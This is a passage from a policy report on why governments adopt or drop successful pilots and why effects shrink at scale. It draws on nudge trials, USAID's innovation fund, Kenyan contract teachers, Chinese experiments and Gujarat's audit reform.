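By that fairly generous measure, cities had adopted 27% of the trials. The rate for all trials started is probably lower, because the unit's records also listed 27 trials that it abandoned for logistical or bureaucratic reasons. If cities adopted none of those, the rate falls to 20%.

This adoption rate is low for measures that were easy to adopt. The nudges cost little, city staff had helped to write them, and lawyers and press officers had usually approved them before the trial. Staff had not forgotten the results either, as city contacts who mentioned a result years later described it correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

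### What the forecasters missed

Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people to predict the study's results. More than half were researchers, and the others included government workers and professional nudge designers. In a brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions with the results.

| Trials | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
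| All | 32% | 27% (20 of 73) |
| No effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, but could be chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive effect, unlikely to be chance | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| New letter or message | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Change to an existing letter or message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters came close to the overall adoption rate but were badly wrong about what drove adoption. They expected cities to adopt clear successes about four times as often as failures, but the actual difference was five percentage points. They also expected it to matter only a little whether a city already sent the letter, but cities were more than five times as likely to adopt a change to an existing letter as to keep a new one. Government workers came closest on this second point, predicting a gap of 22 percentage points between the two kinds of letter when the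 actual gap was 55.

It is unclear from the study whether evidence influences adoption. Cities adopted 38% of the trials in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with about 24 trials in each group, that difference could be real or due to chance. It is also unclear whether staff turnover matters. Cities adopted 33% of the trials where someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, and 19% of those where everyone had left.

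DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the main result to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep doing what they already do. An annual letter has a budget, a date and someone whose job is to send it, so better wording goes into the next mailing. A letter written for a trial has none of these, so when the trial ends, someone has to decide to send it again and find the staff to do it.

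The details fit this explanation. When cities did not adopt a new letter, they sent nothing at all rather than a letter with different wording. Where a letter already existed, cities were more likely to adopt a change that had clearly worked. They adopted nine of the ten such changes and five of the other eleven. But they kept only one of the 23 new letters and messages that had clearly worked, and the 22 they dropped included two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

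Postage can't explain the gap, because the gap was almost the same for emails and texts, which cost next to nothing to send. The quality of a city's government can't explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. But trials weren't randomly assigned to use an existing letter, so some other difference between departments could account for part of the gap.

If cities had adopted every nudge that had a positive effect, the targeted outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The nudges they did adopt produced 0.89 points, about a third of that. For existing letters, cities got 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points, and for new ones 0.32 of a possible 2.48. These figures assume that the effects last. They also use the best-performing version in each trial, which was often partly lucky, so the true gains are probably smaller. The share of the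 possible gain that cities missed is more reliable than the size of the gain.

DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city staff what would have helped in cases where the city had dropped a successful nudge. They received answers about 25 such trials, and also surveyed 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups ranked backing from senior decision-makers first, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. One respondent described evaluation as an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs that gets dropped unless a manager expects it.

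Counting only adoptions misses some of the trials' effects. After 22% of the trials, city staff said the trial had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or run their own trials. This was more common after clear successes and did not depend on whether the letter already existed. The evidence is weaker because it relies on what staff happened to mention, but it suggests that good results can influence a government beyond the original letter.

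### Development Innovation Ventures

A second complete set of pilots comes from foreign aid and is judged by a different measure of success. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) in 2010 to fund new ways of helping people in poor countries. Anyone could apply for up to $200,000 for a pilot, $1.5 million for a larger test or $15 million to expand something that had already worked. In ten years DIV made 252 awards worth $172 million, according to USAID's *A Decade of Turning Bright Ideas into Global Solutions* (2021).

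The money was mostly public, and some of the projects were products that companies sell, so DIV measured how many people each project reached, not whether a government adopted it. Nine of the first 43 innovations (21%) reached more than a million people. That is close to the 27% adoption rate in American cities, but Chinese ministries have extended 54% of their regional policy experiments nationwide.

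DIV's founders followed the example of venture capital and relied on a few large successes to make up for the rest. Michael Kremer, the economist who co-founded DIV, and three colleagues tested whether this had worked by comparing the benefits of a few successes with the cost of every award from the same period. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* explains that only five of the nine large successes had good enough data: road safety stickers, water treatment dispensers, cheap glasses, software for health workers and digital attendance monitoring. Together these five produced an estimated $17 in social benefit for every dollar in the whole portfolio.

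This method is conservative about the other awards, since it counts their benefits as zero. It is less conservative about the five, because the estimate depends on how much each person gained and how much of the credit belongs to DIV. The thumbprint machines that Karnataka installed and then dropped were also a form of digital attendance monitoring, which shows that the benefits of such technology depend heavily on how officials use it. The published figures should also be read with caution, because they vary and all come from people involved in running the fund. USAID's report gives the five innovations' benefits as $281 million in one place and $154 million in another, with the same ratio of 17 to 1 for both. An earlier estimate was 5 to 1, and the latest is 39 to 1.

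Kremer and colleagues also compared the innovations that spread with those that didn't. The ones that spread tended to cost little per person and to use existing distribution networks, often a government's. DellaVigna and colleagues report that innovations using such networks were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build their own, though they note that lower cost may explain some of the difference. With only nine large successes, it is hard to separate the effect of cost from that of distribution.

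The fund itself stopped taking applications in 2017, when its budget was uncertain. Congress kept it going the next year by reserving money for it, an amount that had reached $30 million a year by 2021. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated DIV along with the rest of USAID.

In February 2026 DIV's former leaders reopened it as a private non-profit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two donors. One is anonymous and the other is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder that had already granted $45 million to DIV when it was part of the government, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. According to the DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026), $20 million went to earlier grantees who had lost their USAID money, and the other $28 million has to last four years, which is $7 million a year. The fund aims to give out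 $25 million a year, a little over half of what DIV had at USAID, so it will need to raise much more.

This reversed the usual handover from private to public funding, because a public programme ended up depending on private donors. DIV lost its funding in a decision about the whole agency, despite having supporters in both parties and a strong estimated return. Mexico's cash transfers and the federal matched savings programme also lost their funding despite favourable trials. Kremer argues that the innovations DIV supported are less vulnerable to such cuts, because they generally earn revenue or get money from governments in the countries where they operate. That may be true of the ones that have already spread, but DIV's pilots still relied on its grants when the funding ended.

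### Experiments on officials

Adoption records show what governments did, but not what officials knew or thought when they decided. Researchers have studied that by running experiments on officials.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments run with a national association of municipalities in Brazil. In one, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, could give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, about three quarters changed their estimate of how well such programmes work.

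The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. At a convention in 2016, a lottery decided which of 1,818 mayors were invited to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers. The speaker described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors left with a written summary. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers contacted town halls 15 to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session had raised that share by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all invited mayors, the gain was about four points.

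This is strong evidence that telling mayors about research can change what their governments do, but it doesn't show that the findings persuaded them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without citing any studies might have worked as well. The policy was also about as cheap and simple as a policy can be.

Officials are less good at judging how much to trust a result. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed government officials, aid agency staff and researchers at workshops run by two development banks. They asked each person how large an effect they expected a programme to have, showed them study results, and asked again. Some results had a narrow confidence interval (the range in which the true effect probably lies), and others had a wide one.

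People gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval. Together, these biases would lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, within a range 31% too narrow. Researchers showed much the same biases as officials. Giving people the sample size worked better than showing them the equivalent confidence interval, and anyone writing up a pilot could easily do this.

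Officials also give great weight to local advice. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 officials and aid staff to choose between imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment. Officials would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation came from their own country. The typical conditional cash transfer raises enrolment by about five points, so an expert's recommendation could matter more to officials than the entire effect of such a programme. However, both estimates are imprecise, and the one for expert advice is only marginal evidence of a real preference.

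### What officials choose and what governments do

Another experiment, reported in *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), gave officials much more detailed summaries. It showed 1,713 people working in American local government pairs of imaginary programmes and asked which they would recommend. Tables described the programmes using 15 kinds of information, which the researchers varied at random.

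Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Support from the council, the department or the public raised the likelihood by 8.9 points, low cost by 5.7 and a good fit with existing processes by 5.4. Study quality mattered little. Officials were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme tested in a randomised trial than one tested by asking a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also tended to assume that a study reporting a large effect was a better study.

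Programmes with large effects did more than 10 points better when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points. By that measure, a funder who reports a 43% fall in arrests will do better than one who reports the same fall as half a percentage point.

Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 72% of those who did were Democrats or leaned that way, so the exact figures may not hold for local government as a whole. Even so, the survey differs sharply from the 73 city trials on the influence of existing procedures, which made a difference of about five points in the survey and 55 in practice. The forecasters also underestimated this influence. The two studies may be closer on the influence of a large effect, which made a difference of 28 points in the survey. Adoption rates differed by 21 points between the city trials with the largest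 effects and those with the smallest, although that could be chance.

The difference probably comes from what each study asked of people. Officials in the survey only had to recommend a programme once, on paper. Adoption in the cities required someone to keep sending a letter each year, even after the people who had run the trial had moved on to other work. Officials choosing between two summaries can easily underrate the importance of a routine for doing this.

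A short talk changed policy in some Brazilian towns, while American departments that had helped to produce their own evidence often did nothing with it. One possible reason is that the Brazilian session was for mayors, who could order the letters themselves, whereas American staff had said they lacked this kind of backing. Existing routines may also have helped in Brazil. When DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data, the session appeared to have far more influence on the content of letters in towns that were already sending them. This is only a hint, because a different reading of the same data fits about as well.

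The experiments differ on how much officials care about sample size. Brazilian officials would pay more to see a larger study, and *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) found that American education officials also preferred larger studies. In the survey by Spohn and colleagues, raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only about three points. One likely reason is that officials in the first two studies were asked which research they wanted to see, while those in the third were asked which programme they wanted to run. People may know what makes a study good but overlook its quality when it reports a large effect.

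The findings also differ on whether location matters. Nakajima's officials preferred studies from places like their own, and the officials surveyed by Vivalt and colleagues wanted evaluations from their own country. The Brazilian officials did not value studies from developing countries above American ones, but none of the studies offered to them was Brazilian, so that experiment couldn't test whether they preferred evidence from their own country.

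Research reports seldom give officials the information they need to decide whether to adopt a programme. *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (Spohn, Linos and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort nearly 16,000 documents, most of them from collections meant to help governments find programmes that work. Only 14% met basic standards for showing that a programme caused its results, and just 55 programmes had two or more such studies that mostly agreed on a benefit. The companion survey of the same documents found that only about 30% gave any information on cost and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context. The language model will have made some errors, but probably too few to account for gaps this large.

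## When an effect survives the move from pilot to public programme

A measure may not have the effect its pilot found once a government adopts it. Sometimes the pilot's estimate was too high. A ministry may deliver less than a charity did, or the pilot may have run in unusually favourable places, with staff who worked harder because people were watching. A national programme can also change prices, or provoke opponents who ignored a small trial. Researchers have studied most of these causes separately, and some matter much more than others.

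### Estimates that were too high to begin with

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared two collections of trials of nudges like those that American cities tested on their letters. One came from academic journals, and the other included every comparable trial run by two units that work with American governments, 126 trials covering 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

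The journal trials were much smaller. In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the government units' trials. With 484 people, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. A smaller effect can still reach statistical significance by luck, but only if the estimate is about 4.4 points or higher. If the true effect were 1.4 points, a typical journal trial that reported a significant gain would therefore have overstated it at least threefold.

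Researchers and editors tend to pass over trials that by chance found little effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. Their 2022 paper attributes about 70% of the gap between the average effects in academic and government trials, 8.7 and 1.4 percentage points, to this selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. Academics used in-person contact more, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. This smaller part of the gap is closer to what people usually mean when they say that an effect shrank at scale.

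A funder can make the same mistake without publishing anything. Suppose a foundation pays for ten pilots, each testing a measure that truly adds two points, and each trial has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of four points. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of about eight points, and the foundation will probably take that one to the government.

People who have seen complete records are harder to mislead. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government units' average result, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Among people who worked on nudges professionally, the median was 1.95 points.

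### Who delivers the service

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for schools to hire extra teachers on short contracts, who would earn much less than civil servants. Charities had already run trials of contract teachers in Kenya and India, and test scores had risen. Schools could remove ineffective contract teachers more easily than civil servants, by not renewing their contracts.

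Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the result depended on who ran the scheme. They used a lottery to divide 192 crowded state primary schools from all eight provinces into three groups of 64. The Ministry of Education managed a contract teacher at each school in the first group, the local branch of the charity World Vision managed one on an identical contract at each school in the second, and the third group got no extra teachers. British and Australian aid money helped pay for the research.

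After 17 months, pupils in the World Vision schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to move an average pupil up about seven places in a ranking of 100. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Those figures are adjusted for how well each school was doing before the trial. The ministry's schools started slightly ahead, and without the adjustment the two gains are 0.15 and 0.12, so most of the contrast disappears. Bold and colleagues had good reasons to adjust. They had assigned the schools by drawing coloured balls from bags, found no sign of tampering, and got similar results from several other checks. But people often cite this trial as proof that governments can't reproduce what charities do, and its evidence for that is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

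The two sets of teachers had similar qualifications, so the ministry's management of the scheme probably explains the difference in results. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that the ministry's teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two for World Vision's. They were in class on 63% of visits, compared with 73% for World Vision's teachers, though that difference could be due to chance. The ministry's schools also got fewer monitoring visits. An extra month's delay in pay was associated with a drop in pupils' progress equal to about a third of the gap between the two versions.

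World Vision could not have run the national scheme, because it worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts. Kenyan primary schools received about $4 million a year in foreign aid through charities, while the ministry's budget was $731 million. A charity's pilot in such a country is useful mainly for predicting what the government could do, and Bold and colleagues found that it predicted this poorly.

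### Political reaction

In October 2010, four months into the trial and before its results were in, Kenya's government gave in to political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers, nearly one for every school in the country. The teachers' union sued and held a series of protests that ended in a national strike. In September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants, which removed the threat of dismissal that was supposed to make them work harder.

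The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the ministry seem to have expected similar treatment. In later interviews, 38% of them said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of World Vision's teachers. Pupils in the ministry's schools also gained less if their teacher had met union representatives or worked alongside one of the 18,000. Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between the two versions to the political conflict, but this estimate is only suggestive because it relies on interviews with 111 teachers and on comparisons that were not randomised.

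The ministry also expanded a weaker version than it could have chosen. The trial varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee, which included parents, was trained to supervise them. Under the ministry, the combination of higher pay, central hiring and trained committees did best, with a gain of 0.53 standard deviations, though that figure comes from only four schools. The national scheme dropped the committee training, and the trial version most like it was among the worst performers.

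In their paper on how Pratham's classes reached state schools, Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues list political reaction among the reasons a small trial can mislead. A reform that threatens someone's income may go unnoticed in a few villages but meet organised resistance across a country. The Bihar anti-corruption pilot was large enough to provoke that resistance, so any government considering the reform could see what it would have to overcome.

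### Where the pilot ran

Even many successful trials can overstate how well a programme will work elsewhere if they all ran in unusually good places. The company Opower mails households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million American households. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but by an average of 1.26% at the next 101.

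Ten successful trials with half a million households around the country, which most officials would regard as ample evidence, led to overestimates of the savings at later sites. Allcott used detailed data on those households to predict the later savings, allowing for differences in income, house size and heating, and the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, that error would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

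Power companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up first, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Investor-owned companies mostly waited until others had shown that the reports worked, and their customers responded less. Many companies also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added everyone else later. Little of the difference between companies was deliberate, because nobody knew at the start where the reports would work best. A funder can therefore unintentionally end up with pilot sites that overstate the effect.

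Medicine has the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott cites later research showing significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

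Bias from the choice of pilot sites is not universal. In their study of China, which also covers site choice, Wang and Yang cite research by Gechter and Meager that found little of this bias in trials of cash transfers and small loans. The simplest protection is to choose pilot sites by lottery from all the places the programme would eventually serve.

### Extra effort during the trial

China's central government regularly tests policies in selected regions before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studies these experiments since 1980 and finds that local politicians made efforts during the trials that they did not continue afterwards. For a 2021 version of the paper, Wang and Yang traced 633 experiments through almost 20,000 government documents.

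Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted. During an experiment, participating counties spent about 5% more than usual on the policy area being tested, especially when their leaders had good prospects of promotion. When a policy later became national, counties outside the trial did not increase their spending in the same way.

The sites were also unrepresentative. In about 80% of the experiments, they were richer on average than the places left out, although the government's guidance calls for a balanced choice. Personal connections also affected the choice of sites. When a minister had previously worked in a province, that province got 29% more of the ministry's experiments.

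Wang and Yang also tested whether the central government allowed for such advantages when it judged the results. Some counties had a windfall from land sales during an experiment, unrelated to the policy on trial, because interest rates had changed and they had land suitable for building. Yet if a county's land revenue doubled, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national. Officials apparently credited the policy with results that came from the windfall.

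After national adoption, the effect of these policies on economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than it had been inside them. That is a much bigger drop than Allcott found for energy reports, but the estimate is rougher. The government did not choose the sites at random, many things affect a county's growth, and the figure combines the effects of site choice, the extra effort and differences in how places carried out the policy.

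Few foundations have to deal with ambitious county leaders, but the charities they fund have a similar reason to make a pilot succeed, because their next grant may depend on it. They may assign their best staff, and the funder may solve problems with a phone call that would take a ministry months. None of this is dishonest, and some of it is sensible when a service is new, but the pilot's results reflect both the service and a level of attention that will end with the grant.

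A broad trial can reveal a weakness that a narrow one would miss. One Chinese experiment let provinces deal directly with counties on their budgets, bypassing the cities in between. It began in richer counties, whose economies then grew faster, and later spread to poorer ones, which did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the policy nationally.

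How well a policy transfers may also depend on how free localities are to adapt it. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) found that tighter central control since 2013 has led Chinese localities to adapt policies less to their own conditions, often at an economic cost.

### Prices and competition for the same places

A pilot that trains 50 welders in a large city will not change what welders earn, but a programme that trains 5,000 might lower their pay, and later trainees would then gain less than the first 50 did. A limited supply of something else can cause a similar problem, as the limited number of jobs did in the French trial of job placement help.

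Expansion can also raise the cost of running a service. Even in a Kenyan trial with only 128 contract teacher posts, schools that offered the higher salary had a teacher in post for a larger share of months, by about 12 percentage points. Bold and colleagues suggest that a shortage of candidates in some areas could limit a low-cost national programme.

But researchers who look for price effects don't always find them. Prices barely rose in the Kenyan villages where GiveDirectly gave out large sums of cash. IPA's *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* cites a study of the Graduation programme in several countries that checked wages and livestock prices among non-participants and found no harm. One likely reason is that traders could bring in more goods or animals as demand rose. Job vacancies and flats near good schools are harder to add, so job coaching and housing vouchers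 probably carry a greater risk.

Trials can measure these effects if researchers assign both areas and individuals by lottery. In a two-stage version described by IPA, the first lottery selects villages for the programme, and the second selects people within those villages. Researchers can then compare people left out in programme villages with people in untouched villages to see whether the programme helped or harmed those who were not in it. This requires a larger and more expensive trial.

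### How much to discount a result

An official can roughly adjust for some of these problems with a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a pilot of job coaching raises employment by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, which is about what a trial with 300 people in each group would give. Similar programmes have raised employment by an average of 2 points, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 3.

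The best estimate lies between 8 and 2, and where it lies depends on how precise each figure is. Precision is one divided by the square of the uncertainty, so the pilot's precision is 1/16 and that of the earlier evidence is 1/9. Each figure's weight is its share of the total precision:

- Weight on the pilot: (1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/9) = 0.36
- Weight on the earlier evidence: 1 − 0.36 = 0.64
- Combined estimate: (0.36 × 8) + (0.64 × 2) = 2.88 + 1.28 = 4.16 points
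- If the government delivers 60% of the intended service: 0.6 × 4.16 = 2.5 points

The estimate has fallen by more than two-thirds, and the statistical adjustment accounts for more of the fall than incomplete delivery does. If the programme costs $600 per person regardless of how much of the service is delivered, each additional job costs $7,500 at the pilot's 8 points and $24,000 at 2.5 points. The combined estimate of 4.16 has a standard deviation of 2.4, so the true effect at full delivery could plausibly be between about zero and nearly 9 points.

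The result changes a lot with the inputs, as some variations on the same example show.

| Assumptions | Weight on the pilot | Estimate at full delivery | Estimate at 60% delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36% | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Pilot with 16 times as many people (standard error of 1) | 90% | 7.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Similar programmes averaged 0 | 36% | 2.9 points | 1.7 points |
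| Similar programmes averaged 6 | 36% | 6.7 points | 4.0 points |

The method assumes that errors and true effects both follow a bell curve, and that the pilot belongs with the programmes used for comparison. An official should choose those programmes before seeing the pilot's result. The average effect of those programmes must come from complete records. An average taken from journals might be 6 when the true figure is 2, and the official would then barely discount the pilot's result. If the average is accurate, the method also corrects for a funder having picked the best of several pilots.

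The last step assumes that 60% of the service produces 60% of the effect, which is probably the weakest assumption. In Kenya, the ministry's schools had a contract teacher in post for fewer months than World Vision's, and the teachers were in class less often. Together, these differences suggest that the ministry delivered about 77% as much teaching. If the effect were proportional, its pupils would have gained about 0.14 standard deviations, but the estimate was 0.02. Although the trial was too small to rule out 0.14, some services may lose most of their value without a key part, such as a believable threat of dismissal. The calculation also leaves out favourable sites, extra effort during the pilot and effects on prices, so 2.5 points could still be too high.

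### What a trial can reveal about other places

Angus Deaton, an economist, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, raise a more basic objection in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They accept that a good trial can show a measure's average effect on the people who took part, but argue that the trial alone cannot show whether the measure will have the same effect elsewhere.

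They argue that a measure never produces a result by itself, but depends on what they call support factors. A contract teacher, for example, improves learning only if the pay arrives, the parents' committee monitors the teacher, and the teacher expects to lose the job after a bad year. Random assignment balances these factors between the groups, so researchers can estimate the effect without knowing what the factors are. This is the great advantage of a randomised trial, but it also means that the result does not identify the factors. To predict the effect in a new place, researchers need theory, observation and local knowledge to work out which factors matter and check whether the new place has them.

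Deaton and Cartwright also do not think that repeating a trial solves the problem. They borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that is fed by a farmer every morning and concludes that his arrival means food, until the day he comes to kill it. The chicken's evidence was consistent, but it did not know why the farmer was feeding it. In *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2012) quote a related warning from Daron Acemoglu that evidence about one policy change is "not in itself sufficient" to predict what will happen when governments encourage the policy more widely.

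Allcott's results support the critics on prediction, since ten trials with consistent results were a poor guide to the effect in the next hundred. But Allcott also estimated the savings at the early sites without using the control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the reports began, and those estimates were substantially wrong. Randomised trials from other sites were a better guide to the effect at a particular site than a non-randomised study of the site itself. An official who ignores trials because their results don't transfer perfectly may therefore rely on worse evidence.

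Researchers who run trials also reply that they can test the support factors directly, as Bold and colleagues did when they assigned the same contract to a charity and a ministry by lottery. Pratham's successive trials in state schools also tested these factors, and Indonesia's lottery among districts avoided the need to extrapolate from a small pilot.

This reply is persuasive for the factors that researchers think to test, but no trial can test every factor. The Kenyan trial compared 16 versions of the scheme, so some versions had only four schools. Researchers need the kind of knowledge that Deaton and Cartwright describe to decide which conditions are worth varying.

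The disagreement matters most to an official who has one good trial from another country and little other evidence. Under the discounting method, the official would count the trial as partial evidence and combine it with the record of similar programmes. Deaton and Cartwright would ask why anyone should treat the new place as similar. The method assumes similarity from the start, so someone who knows the place has to supply the reasons. If nobody can, a small local trial is a better use of money than a national programme.

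### When transfer is likely

IPA's guide gives funders a checklist for designing pilots with expansion in mind. Taken with the evidence from Kenya, China and the American trials, it suggests that an effect is most likely to survive when:

- The estimate comes from a large trial or several trials, and the funder has kept records of those that failed.
- The government's own staff delivered the pilot. If the funder must hire people, IPA suggests choosing them by lottery from everyone the government could realistically employ, instead of picking the best candidates.
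- The sites resemble the places the programme will serve. When an African ministry could afford to pilot Teaching at the Right Level in only one district, IPA helped it use national records to find school zones close to the country's average.
- The pilot had no more money, supervision or attention per person than the government will provide.
- The government keeps the parts that produced the effect. In Liberia, a school farming programme improved learning only when it involved parents.
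- The programme does not make people compete for a fixed number of jobs or homes, or the trial measured what happened to those left out.
- People who stand to lose from the measure have already had a chance to oppose it, and it has survived.

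## Tested reforms of audits and inspection outside AI

Oversight is harder to pilot than a benefit such as a voucher or cash payment, and the results are harder to judge. People rarely object to receiving a benefit, but a factory that faces stricter inspection bears the cost of a reform that helps its neighbours, so it may go to court or hide violations.

A charity can hand out its own money, but it needs a regulator to make factories admit inspectors, so the regulator has to be a partner from the start. If the pilot relies on factories that volunteer, the worst offenders will probably stay out.

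An oversight pilot succeeds if firms report truthfully and obey the rule, but their reports alone can't show whether they do either. If auditors find violations at 10 of 100 factories before a reform and at 40 after it, pollution may have risen, or honest auditors may have replaced lenient ones. To tell which happened, researchers need a pollution measurement that neither the factories nor their auditors control.

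### Auditors chosen by the factories they audited

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

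The plants chose and paid the auditors. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. The court had tried to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

The audit results had little credibility. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, but a full set of measurements cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken them all. HKS Case Program (2016), a Harvard teaching case, reports that plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports, and lost in 2010. Hardik Shah, a senior official at the board, had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were holding back, but no proof.

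In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked auditors' measurements under the old system by sending engineering college staff to the plants, unannounced, to repeat them. For particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's chimney, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

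Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Some of the plants that auditors placed in this band were actually much cleaner. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure, even at clean plants. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal.

### Four changes at once

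The board and the researchers tested a reformed system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Because the board imposed the rules, plants could not choose their group, though around three in ten in each group submitted no audit in a given year. The reform had four parts:

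- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to match auditors with plants, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- **Pay from a common pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a fund raised for the study. That covered the cost of the work and a small profit, whatever the report said.
- **Repeat checks.** The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
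- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that repeat checks found there | 19% | 14% |
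| Readings of all pollutants wrongly reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Readings within the limit six months after the last audit | 57% | 60% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%, although auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit. The improvement can't be due to better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms audited plants under both the old and new rules in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

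The trial was too small to test each part of the reform separately, so the evidence on which parts mattered is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants and stayed flat at the others. The repeat checks also seem to have worked on their own, because auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

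Only reasoning supports the other two parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that without checks, auditors would have pocketed the higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

### Less pollution, but not much more compliance

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction in both air and water pollutants, but the fall in air pollution was small and could be due to chance. Almost all of the measured improvement was in water, even though false reporting had fallen more for air.

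The average also depends heavily on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and most remained over the limit. These plants responded to honest reports because they had reason to fear the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than one in ten cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

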